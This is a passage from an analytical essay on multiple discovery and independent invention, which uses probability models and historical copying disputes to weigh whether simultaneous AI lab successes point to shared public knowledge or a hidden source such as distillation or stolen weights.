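Differing definitions explain some of the gap between 3% and 38%, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Potter counted rivals who were years apart or who narrowly missed the result, whereas a patent interference required two applicants to claim substantively the same invention. The better explanation for the gap is that many more teams work on problems that people can see are important.

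Hill and Stein tested this with their protein records. They predicted how many citations each structure would earn, using only facts that scientists could have known before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Structures with higher predicted citations drew more teams, and the busiest group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved separately averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Similarly, highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's survey were more likely to have lost a race.

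Clancy uses the rates to estimate what would have happened if a discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea in any one year is a constant p, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. For p between 2% and 3%, that is between 67% and 54%, so an ordinary idea would more likely than not stay undiscovered for two decades. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy thinks plausible for important work, the figure drops to 12%. These estimates are rough because the 10% is an assumption, and the yearly chance may rise as surrounding knowledge fills in or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

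Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science and technology don't depend on any one discoverer, but that the smaller ideas branching from them do. The most vulnerable would be those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried about these. His list includes some inventions that few people valued at first, and the overall rate was still high, but he did not calculate a separate rate for them and regards this as weak evidence.

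### How much could be chance?

Some multiples would occur even if researchers chose their problems blindly. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded men reaching for apples on a tree. With a thousand men and a thousand apples, some apples would get several hands and many would get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea in the 1970s and compared it with the historical lists of multiples.

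The mathematics is that of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event occurs when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of producing it. If every idea is found μ times on average, the probability that a particular idea is found exactly k times is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With an average of one discovery per idea, 37% of ideas are never found, 37% are found once, 18% twice and 8% more often. Ideas found more than once then make up 42% of those found at all, so anyone who looked only at found ideas might conclude that discoveries are more or less inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

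For nearly every idea to be found, the average number of discoverers per idea would have to be much higher. With an average of five, fewer than 1% of ideas would be missed, but the typical discovery would have four or five discoverers. Most multiples on the historical lists have only two, and Simonton found that an average of around one matched the lists fairly well. On this model, multiples can occur even if a great many discoverable things go undiscovered.

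Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that scientists can see each other's work. Rivals drop a problem once somebody has solved it, as Merton had noted, so each discovery lowers the chance that someone else will make it too. A discovery with two recorded discoverers may have had ten people working on it, eight of whom gave up. If so, the lists understate how many people could have made a discovery, and the low average that Simonton found is weaker evidence of how many ideas would be missed.

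Li and colleagues found another problem with the simple model. In all four data sets they examined, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 collected by Simonton, discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than a single Poisson distribution predicts. With an average of one discoverer per idea, that distribution predicts one idea found six times for every 360 found twice.

The long tail does not show that discoveries are inevitable, although Li and colleagues take it as support for Merton's belief that they are. A long tail also appears if some problems are crowded and most are not. Suppose that 10 ideas in every 100 are found 5.5 times on average and the other 90 only half a time. The overall average is still one, but about five ideas in every 100 are found six times or more, compared with about one in 1,700 if every idea had the same average. The crowded ideas are almost never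 missed, but about 55 of the other 90 are. This invented example fits both the long tail and Clancy's conclusion that only the important ideas have much protection.

### What isolation and contact do

Two wars that cut researchers off from one another come close to an experiment on whether discoveries become possible everywhere at the same time. If they do, the isolation should have made little difference to what researchers discovered.

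After the First World War began in 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles, translated into English, and found that the two sides' research grew less alike each year of the war. The divergence stopped once journals circulated again, but the two bodies of research did not fully converge.

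Borjas and Doran found that Soviet and American mathematicians, separated by the Cold War, had come to specialise in different fields. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans largely neglected. After contact resumed, Soviet work helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. How much the separation had held back either side overall is less clear, since Borjas and Doran found no dramatic change in the amount or influence of mathematics once the two communities could mix.

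These studies show that isolated groups choose different problems, but not that they would fail at the same one. Some important results did appear on both sides. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow found roughly equivalent versions of a theorem that is now fundamental to computer science (Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). A more striking case is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and historians who looked for a connection concluded that there was none.

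*The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) also examines contact between competitors, in this case engineers who met regularly to set standards for mobile phones. It matches patent applications to records of 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010, which name 939 participants from 53 firms. Kang and Bekkers could therefore compare inventors who had only received the same documents with inventors who had also attended the same meetings.

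Meeting in person and sharing documents were both associated with more similar inventions, and meeting had the larger effect. Kang and Bekkers write in their summary that meeting made similar inventions up to about five times as likely, but their detailed results are more modest. There, the effect of meeting was four to five times the effect of sharing documents, for patents linked by any citation. On their strictest test, whether an examiner had used one patent to block the other, about one pair in 10,000 matched, and a meeting added one or two more per 10,000. Engineers who attend the same meeting may already have been working on the same problem, and the records cannot show whether anyone stole an idea.

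### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of calculation that had been open since 1979. The proofs appeared about four hours apart, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Both companies used AI models to solve the problem, so the case is a recent test of how much one can infer from a same-day result.

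The problem concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, and they differ only in that the determinant has some minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why the minus signs matter. The determinant has shortcuts that let the number of additions and multiplications grow only as a fixed power of the table's size, n. The companies proved that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). A fixed power of n equals 2 raised to a constant times log n, so it eventually falls behind.

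Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. On a first reading, he thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs use an elaborate step to compress a calculation, then apply diagonalisation, a very old method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses the geometric approach that mathematicians had developed specifically for this question. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in certain key steps.

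The weaker bound suggests that OpenAI did not simply rework Anthropic's paper, since a copyist could have kept the stronger result. The shared route is harder to interpret, because it may be the only one that works, or both models may have drawn on the same earlier mathematics. A news item on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho), calls the proofs independent but gives no evidence. Neither Aaronson nor 张 reports when OpenAI's model found its proof. OpenAI might have had the proof for weeks and published it after seeing Anthropic's announcement, or the announcement might have helped OpenAI finish.

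The shared announcement date of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs is weak evidence about when the discoveries happened. A month earlier, on 26 October, the same two companies both said that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how long certain problems take to solve, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports. Two same-day pairs in a month are more likely to reflect how rivals time their announcements than how quickly their models find results. The VP ≠ VNP proofs were probably written separately, but nobody has shown that the teams knew nothing of each other's progress.

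Rival researchers can now also have an AI model in common. In July a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two cryptographers in the University of California system separately proved the same result in cryptography. Both teams had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways, according to Hall in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. The model could lead both towards the same proof without either team seeing the other's work.

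Mathematicians have long shared less active tools, which Whitty calls "unlocking ideas". Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a 1926 conjecture about permanents, both using the same inequality from geometry. Whitty expected computerised proof to make such coincidences rarer, since heavy machinery tends to confine a problem to a small group who coordinate their work. The 2026 proofs coincided despite relying on such machinery, because two competing companies each had it.

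### A goal as visible as a frontier model

A frontier model is a highly visible goal. Every lab can see from public benchmarks what its rivals have achieved, and investors and governments reward whoever catches up. Frontier models should therefore be compared with Potter's major inventions rather than with an average protein or patent. Several inventors succeeded or nearly succeeded in 38% of Potter's cases, and the rate may be higher for frontier models because so many well-funded teams are working on them.

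Five successes are still more than the usual two. In the simple chance model, with an average of one discovery per idea, fewer than one idea in 250 would be found five or more times. For the crowded problems in the invented example above, with an average of 5.5, the share would be 64%. So whether a given number of successes is surprising depends almost entirely on how many capable labs were trying, and the Chinese labs were clearly working on a crowded problem.

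The comparison is limited because Potter's rivals were often years apart, whereas the Chinese labs reached similar levels within months. Some of his supposedly independent inventors may also have learned more from one another than historians know. The labs read the same papers and watched the same competitors, which would tend to synchronise their progress even if no secrets leaked.

The rates also apply to the goal, not to every choice made along the way. Several labs building a strong model is the kind of multiple Potter found to be common. Two labs separately arriving at the same minor training detail is closer to Clancy's twigs, where the chance of an independent match within a year may be a few per cent or less.

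## Can simultaneous success tell ripe knowledge from a hidden source?

Simultaneous success is good evidence that the labs had something in common, but poor evidence of what it was. The German-American philosopher Hans Reichenbach studied this kind of inference in *The Direction of Time*, which his wife Maria edited and published in 1956, three years after his death. His common cause principle applies to events that occur together more often than they would by chance. For two events A and B, this means that

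P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Reichenbach held that if events A and B are correlated but neither caused the other, something earlier must have made both more likely. This common cause must account for the whole correlation, so once we know whether it occurred, learning that A happened should not change how likely we think B is. Reichenbach called this "screening off".

His example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill on the same night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. Suppose the restaurant where they eat serves tainted food on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but because they eat at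 the same restaurant, both are ill on 7.3%.

When both are ill on the same night, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted and a 12% chance that they fell ill for separate reasons. A pattern over many nights is therefore good evidence of a common cause, but one night doesn't prove that there was one on that occasion. The Chinese labs' success is more like one night than a long run.

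The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a counterexample to the principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread, yet nobody thinks the two have a common cause. One reply, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that successive years are not independent samples, so the figures do not show a correlation of the kind Reichenbach meant. Whether or not that reply succeeds, matching upward curves are weak evidence of a connection between two labs, because the benchmark scores of any two labs that keep improving will rise together.

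Sober concluded in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* that the principle is false as Reichenbach stated it, but that its correct part concerns likelihood.

### Comparing explanations by likelihood

In statistics, the likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to what we observed, not the probability that the explanation is true. According to the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1965, an observation favours one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Multiplying the odds held before the observation (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the updated odds.

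Seminar slides on Sober's book *Ockham's Razors* illustrate the method with an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which two students hand in identical papers. The match is far more probable if they copied the same file from the internet than if they worked separately, so it strongly favours copying. But suppose the teacher had also given the class a model answer and allowed them to copy it. Two students who did so would hand in identical papers too. The match would still be strong evidence against separate work, but the teacher could not tell from it whether anyone had cheated.

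Ripe knowledge and a hidden source are both common causes, so the teacher's difficulty arises with the AI labs as well. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large it is. Suppose that five labs try to reach the frontier and at least four succeed. If each lab has the same chance of success, p, the probability of this result is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The first term is the probability that exactly four of the five labs succeed, whichever one fails, and the second is the probability that all five succeed. The formula treats the labs as independent once we know which explanation is true, as screening off requires.

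| Explanation (invented numbers) | Each lab's chance of success | Chance that at least four of five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected luck | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| Ripe knowledge | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Hidden source | 0.9 | 0.92 |

Success by four or five labs is about 110 times as probable under ripe knowledge as under unconnected luck, and about 137 times as probable under a hidden source. This all but rules out luck, but it favours a hidden source over ripe knowledge by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 for ripe knowledge should now hold odds of 3.2 to 1, lowering its probability from 80% to 76%.

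Even if a hidden source guaranteed success, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.74, or 1.36, and the odds would still be nearly 3 to 1 for ripe knowledge. If instead the labs had a 0.9 chance of success with ripe knowledge and 0.8 with a hidden source, perhaps because stolen methods are hard to use without the people who developed them, the same success would slightly favour ripe knowledge.

The conclusion depends on the labs' chance of success with public knowledge alone. If that chance were 0.4 instead of 0.8, at least four labs would succeed only 9% of the time, and their success would move the odds from 4 to 1 for ripe knowledge to about 2.6 to 1 for a hidden source. People who agree about the observation and the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about whether there was a hidden source, because only those who already doubted that the labs could succeed by themselves will find their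 joint success suspicious.

*Sober's Principle of Common Cause and The Problem of Comparing Incomplete Hypotheses* raises a related objection. Causal explanations usually leave their starting conditions unspecified, so they do not give any observation a definite probability. "The labs used a hidden source" is incomplete until someone specifies what the source was, which labs had it and when. Stolen model weights, for example, would give a lab a very different chance of success from a rumour about a training method.

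### What a shared detail adds

Biologists face the same problem when they work out which species are related. Darwin warned in *On the Origin of Species* that useful features are "almost valueless" as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies and fin-like limbs because both swim, and these features would have evolved whether or not the two groups shared a recent ancestor.

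Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, turned Darwin's warning into mathematics. Let p be the probability that a species has a certain trait. If two species both have it, and their supposed common ancestor lived very recently, the likelihood ratio for common over separate ancestry is about 1/p. A trait that 80% of species would have anyway gives a ratio of only 1.25, while one that 2% would have gives a ratio of 50. When the ancestor is less recent, the simplest version of their model gives

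likelihood ratio = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt),

where t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. As t grows, the ratio falls towards 1, because each line has had time to lose what it inherited.

In this mathematics, harmful traits are generally better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones, and neutral ones better than useful ones. But usefulness is only a rough guide to how probable the trait would be without a common source, which determines the strength of the evidence. Almost all living things use the same genetic code to build proteins, and biologists regard this as strong evidence that they are related, even though the code is useful to all of them. A few organisms use slightly different codes, so the usual one is not the only one that works.

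For AI models, the equivalent of a harmful or neutral trait is a shared feature or error that the task did not require. The slides on *Ockham's Razors* illustrate this with the two students. The fact that both essays have paragraphs is hardly evidence of plagiarism, but the same misspelling of the same word is strong evidence. For two labs, the equivalent of the misspelling might be the same odd training setting, when many others would have worked as well.

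Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators find one such detail in the labs' models. They put its probability at 0.02 under ripe knowledge and 0.4 under a hidden source. The second figure is well below 1 because a lab might not have copied that part, or later training might have erased it. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.02, or 20. This one minor detail changes the odds from 3.2 to 1 for ripe knowledge to about 6 to 1 for a hidden source, a far larger shift than the simultaneous success of at least four labs produced.

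If the investigators had looked for this detail and not found it, the odds for ripe knowledge would have risen only from 3.2 to 1 to 5.2 to 1. A copier could easily have lost the detail or removed it on purpose, so its absence is much weaker evidence than its presence.

The ratio of 20 also depends on how the investigators found the detail. If they compared 100 unrelated details, each with a 2% chance of matching by accident, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one match even if nobody had copied. They need to choose the details beforehand or report how many they checked. A second, independent match with the same probabilities would raise the odds to about 125 to 1, but a second mistake in the same copied sentence would add little.

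The labs may also have shared a public source. If the odd setting appears in a published paper or a downloadable model, they are just as likely to have taken it from there as from a hidden source. The match would then show that they shared a source, but not that the source was hidden. To tell a hidden source from a public one, investigators need a detail that was available only from the hidden source.

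### Contact and contribution

A shared arbitrary detail is evidence of contact, meaning that a lab used material from a source or from something derived from it. It does not measure contribution, the part of the lab's capability that it would have lacked without the source. The invented example assumes that a hidden source, if there was one, also explains the success. But the knowledge might have been ripe, and a lab might also have copied something minor. The shared detail is equally probable whether the lab copied something minor or depended on copying for most of what it achieved, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

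Openly distilled models show that contact with a source can be a poor guide to how much the source contributed. Along with R1, DeepSeek released several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results, a few of which appear below. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

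| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |

All three students were distilled from R1, so a phrasing habit inherited from it would prove contact equally well in each. Yet the largest scored two and a half times as high as the smallest on AIME. A student's ability depends heavily on its size and on what it learned before distillation.

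The table does not show how much R1 contributed, because it lacks the students' scores without distillation. Epoch AI made such a comparison by estimating how much pretraining computation would have been needed to reach the same scores without distillation. Distillation reduced that amount severalfold for GPQA Diamond and by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH, a set of competition problems. A source can therefore contribute much more to a lab's score on one test than on another, so a single figure for its contribution would be misleading.

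Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more computation on experiments than on the final training of their models. Labs that could copy a finished recipe would have had little need for so many experiments. This suggests that their own work contributed substantially, though they may have run some of the experiments to get borrowed methods working.

### From open to hidden sources

The labs had a shared source, because all of them read the same published research. The dispute is about which other sources they used, and those range from material anyone may use to stolen material.

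| Shared source | What a lab gets from it | Open or hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and textbooks | Methods, and reasons why they work | Open |
| Open-weight models and public data sets | A working model, or material to train one | Open |
| A rival's announcement or product | Knowledge that something can be done | Open, though the method may be secret |
| Conversation and staff who change employers | Experience, including what failed | Either, depending on whether the information is confidential |
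| A closed model's answers | Examples to train on | Hidden if the lab conceals the use or lacks permission |
| A rival's confidential methods or code | The details of how to do it | Hidden |
| Stolen weights | The model itself | Hidden |

An open shared source can be easy to overlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, British battered fish and Japanese tempura both seem to come from a technique used by the Moors of thirteenth-century Spain and Portugal. Sephardic Jews fleeing persecution took it to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. Somebody who knew only the two dishes might take them for a multiple, although neither country invented the technique or stole it.

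A lab can draw on several sources at once. It might build on a published method, start from another company's open-weight model, hire an engineer who knows which experiments failed, and then train on a closed model's answers. Under Reichenbach's principle, if two events have two common causes, accounting for only one leaves the events correlated. So if the labs' models are still unusually alike after investigators account for the published papers, something else must connect them. It might be a hidden source, or an open one that the investigators missed.

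A hidden source can also spread openly. Suppose one lab covertly distils a closed model and then publishes the weights of its own model. Other labs may openly download those weights and train on them, possibly without knowing about the distillation. The same arbitrary detail might then turn up in all their models, although only the first lab had done anything wrong.

### Learning only that it can be done

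The middle of this range is the case where a rival's success is public but its method is not. Kroeber described this as stimulus diffusion in a 1940 article. According to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1940*, he argued that a general idea can spread easily from one culture to another even when something prevents the details from following. The recipients then have to work out the details themselves.

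The usual example is Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith born in the 1770s. Jordan (2017), in *Writing*, recounts that Sequoyah saw that white settlers could communicate at a distance by making marks on paper, and in 1809 set out to give his own people the same advantage. He knew no English and did not know how its writing worked. He took the shapes of some English letters and numerals, altered others, and used each sign for a whole Cherokee syllable, so that "K" stands for "tso". Jordan says Sequoyah had a working system by 1812, though other accounts date it to 1821. A Cherokee newspaper was using it in 1828.

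Sequoyah's script also illustrates the difference between contact and contribution. The shape of the letter K is arbitrary, so its appearance in his script leaves no doubt that he had seen English writing. But he analysed the sounds of Cherokee and divided them into syllables himself, which he could not have copied from English because its letters don't stand for syllables. English writing contributed some of the shapes and the idea of writing, which may have mattered a great deal, since without it he might never have tried.

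Kroeber's other main example was porcelain, which Europeans admired and bought from China long before they could make it. According to *European Porcelain*, from the University of Hong Kong's art museum, Portuguese traders even brought home samples of kaolin, the essential clay. Nobody in Europe made true porcelain until 1708, when the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger succeeded in Saxony. According to American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry*, he needed only two years where many others had failed because his colleague Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus knew of kaolin deposits nearby and Böttger could build kilns that got hot enough. The Saxon clay was less pliable than the Chinese, so the Europeans could not simply follow a Chinese recipe. Zumbulyadis (2010), in *Bottger's eureka!*, accordingly says that they "reinvented" porcelain.

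Knowing that porcelain was possible gave Europeans a goal, but they could not reach it until somebody had the right clay and a hot enough kiln. Stimulus diffusion thus depends on ripe knowledge. It can bring a discovery forward among people who are nearly able to make it, but it does little for others.

AI developers learn from one another in this way too. Epoch AI describes how labs put more effort into something once another lab shows that it is possible. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many people had thought unbreakable. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months.

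Stimulus diffusion makes the timing of the Chinese releases harder to interpret. The labs would reach each new level together, some months after the Americans, whether they were distilling American models or had only learned from American announcements what was worth attempting. The usual lag of four to eight months therefore fits both explanations. Shared arbitrary details might distinguish them, because somebody who knows only that a result is possible has no details to copy. Sequoyah's script, for example, includes some shapes he copied from Latin letters.

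Stimulus diffusion may leave no trace, so it is hard to disprove. Kroeber admitted that others could use his principle to justify "wildly speculative leaps of historic fancy". Some of his own examples, such as supposed links between ancient Greek and Indian art, are much less well supported than the case of Sequoyah's script.

### Two popular arguments

People who think the Chinese labs did their own work sometimes argue that so many companies can't all have stolen what they needed. The reasoning is sound if the thefts are independent of one another. Suppose each lab has a one in ten chance of stealing what it needs. Then the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000.

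But the thefts need not be separate. One lab's leaked document can reach the others, and thousands of customers can query the same closed model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an easy route exists and, if it does, each lab independently has an 80% chance of using it. The chance that all five use it is then about 3%, more than 3,000 times the earlier figure. A large number of successful labs is therefore strong evidence against separate thefts from five well-guarded companies, but weak evidence against covert distillation, which requires little more than access to the model.

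The opposite argument is that so many labs could not have succeeded at once without help. Jordan describes a similar suspicion about the origin of writing. Sumer and Egypt both had writing slightly before 3000 BC, and signs from the Indus valley may be almost as old. Jordan finds it hard to imagine that there was no connection, but the scripts look quite different, and nobody can be sure who inspired whom or whether anyone did.

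Coincidence is more surprising among the ancient scribes than among the labs, because the scribes had no common literature and were not competing for the same prize. Modern rivals often succeed together without copying when, as Merton noted, enough of them are working on the same problem, so shared attention is part of the common cause. If a useful method appears in print in January and competent labs need six to nine months to build a model with it, all their models will come out between July and October, even if the labs have no contact with each other.

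The labs certainly had help if published papers count, but every scientist has that kind of help. The fact that several labs succeeded at about the same time adds little to the case for theft. It would be more informative to compare labs that could use the suspected source with equally capable labs that could not. If both groups reached the frontier together, the source probably contributed little. If only the labs with access reached it, it would be much harder to explain their success by ripe knowledge alone.

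## How have past suspicions of copying been settled?

Rivals who reach the same result at about the same time often accuse one another of copying. For some old disputes, historians now have private papers, intelligence files and confessions that were unavailable at the time, so they can compare what people suspected with what happened.

### Newton and Leibniz

Isaac Newton worked out his form of the calculus in 1665 and 1666 but published almost nothing about it for decades. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his in 1684. In 1708 the mathematician John Keill wrote that Leibniz had taken Newton's method and changed its name and notation. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, of which Newton was president. A committee of the Society sided with Newton in 1712, in a report that Newton had largely written.

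The committee's case depended on Leibniz having had access to Newton's work, which he did. When Leibniz visited London in 1676, the mathematician John Collins let him take notes from an unpublished manuscript that Newton had written in 1669. Newton also sent Leibniz two long letters on mathematics that year.

Leibniz's own working papers cleared him, but only after the German scholar Carl Immanuel Gerhardt began publishing them in the 1840s. On 29 October 1675, a year before he saw Newton's manuscript, Leibniz first wrote the long S, ∫, that mathematicians still use for an integral. On 11 November he was asking whether d(xy), the tiny change in a product, is simply dx times dy. It isn't, and later that month he had the correct rule,

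d(xy) = x dy + y dx.

Someone copying a finished method would not have needed to work through that mistake. Leibniz's notes on Newton's manuscript cover infinite series (sums with endlessly many terms) but skip the calculus, presumably because he already had his own.

The two men also thought about the subject differently. Newton imagined quantities flowing through time and asked how fast they changed, while Leibniz added and subtracted tiny differences. New symbols alone would have proved little, since Keill accused Leibniz of disguising what he took. *The Newton-Leibniz Priority Dispute* (Cardona, 2000) gives the modern verdict that Newton came first and Leibniz a close second. The papers still need careful handling, because the historian of mathematics W. W. Rouse Ball complained that somebody had altered the date on one of them from 1675 to 1673.

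### Bell and Gray

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone in Washington. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a confidential notice of an invention still in progress. Gray described a transmitter in which the voice moves a wire in a liquid, which varies an electric current. Bell's application mentioned this possibility only briefly, and Lemley notes that Bell hadn't yet got a telephone to work. On 10 March, Bell sent his first intelligible sentence, using a liquid transmitter much like Gray's.

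Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought Bell's company in court until 1879. The case cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat and that Bell had given him $100. But he was a poor witness, because he described himself as an alcoholic who owed money to one of Bell's lawyers, and he had earlier sworn the opposite.

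Bell denied the story under oath. He admitted asking Wilber why the two filings conflicted, but said Wilber had only pointed to a passage in Bell's own application. But in an 1877 letter to Gray, Bell wrote that he knew the caveat had something to do with a wire vibrating in water. That passage in his application mentions a wire dipping into mercury or another liquid, so he might have guessed most of this.

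In 1888 the US Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents by four votes to three and rejected the charge that he had altered his application after seeing Gray's caveat. The decision did not end the argument. In *The Telephone Gambit* (2008), the journalist Seth Shulman pointed out that a sketch Bell made in his laboratory notebook within days of returning from Washington closely resembles the drawing in Gray's caveat.

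The sketch is fairly good evidence of contact but much weaker evidence of contribution. Bell's application also described a different, electromagnetic transmitter, and his company's first commercial telephones used that kind. Even if Wilber told the truth in 1886, Bell may have learned of one useful component without needing it to invent the telephone.

### Goodyear and Hancock

Natural rubber turns sticky in heat and brittle in cold. In 1839 the American inventor Charles Goodyear found that heating it with sulphur prevented both problems, a process now called vulcanisation. Thomas Hancock, who had manufactured rubber in London for two decades, applied for a British patent on a similar process in November 1843, some weeks before Goodyear did.

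Potter excluded Goodyear and Hancock from his count of independent inventions because Hancock apparently began his experiments only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. In an 1857 memoir, Hancock wrote that his friend William Brockedon had shown him small pieces of the American rubber in 1842, but he insisted that he had not analysed them. Alexander Parkes, another inventor in the trade, said that Hancock and Brockedon had both admitted to him that experiments on the samples had helped them understand what Goodyear had done.

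An English court upheld Hancock's patent in the 1850s, after chemists testified that nobody could have discovered the process by examining Goodyear's rubber. The sample probably did not reveal the whole process. Traces of sulphur could suggest an ingredient, but not how long to heat the rubber or at what temperature. Hancock needed about a year of experiments, and one of his methods, dipping rubber into molten sulphur, differed from Goodyear's. The sample gave him a goal and a strong hint, but much of the rest came from his long experience.

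### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. American forecasts had ranged from two years to never, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* The forecasters had not explicitly allowed for spying.

Proof of espionage came within months. American codebreakers had deciphered wartime messages between Soviet intelligence officers. According to a memorandum by the codebreakers' agency (AFSA, 1950), investigators used these messages to identify the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs in August 1949. Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, confessed, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950 (*Catching Fuchs*, History Today). *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names two more spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall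 and David Greenglass. Historians identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

The Soviet account emerged after the Cold War. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian explains that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of an American one. The Soviet bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told him that the Soviets had chosen to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

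Most of the people who built the Soviet atomic bomb did not know that the project used information from spies. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, read the intelligence reports but couldn't reveal where his information came from. His colleagues admired his intuition, or supposed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Decades later, some of them had to accept that work they had believed to be their own had come partly from espionage. Sincere testimony from a project's staff is therefore weak evidence of independence if their leaders control what they know.

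Soviet physicists were nevertheless capable of building a bomb. Before the German invasion in 1941, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in Britain, in their calculations about nuclear explosions. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the memorandum that started the British project, so the two countries' early work shared a public source before any theft.

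Peierls later reviewed Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. He emphasised that Khariton's team had to check everything itself because it couldn't be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. He also listed two advantages that did not come from spying. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and they could read the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of its project.

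Estimates of the time espionage saved mostly fall between six months and three years. History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. In 1951 the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four suspected spies had saved at least 18 months (*Soviet Atomic Espionage*). The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the American project, mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. The journalist Michael Dobbs suggests two or three years in Popular Science's *Secrets, Lies & Atomic Spies*. Holloway thinks the Soviet project would have gone more slowly without intelligence but gives no figure.

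A biographer of Melita Norwood, a British communist who passed on technical papers, gives a much higher estimate, crediting her with saving the Soviet atomic bomb programme five years. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports the claim but calls the book controversial. By that estimate, the crash programme, which took four years, would have taken nine without her.

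All these figures are judgements about something that did not happen. The congressional staff reversed the two countries' positions and wrote that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. That is a reasonable measure of the effort the Americans had spent on false leads, but it equals the time the Soviet Union saved only if ignorance was what held the Soviet project up.

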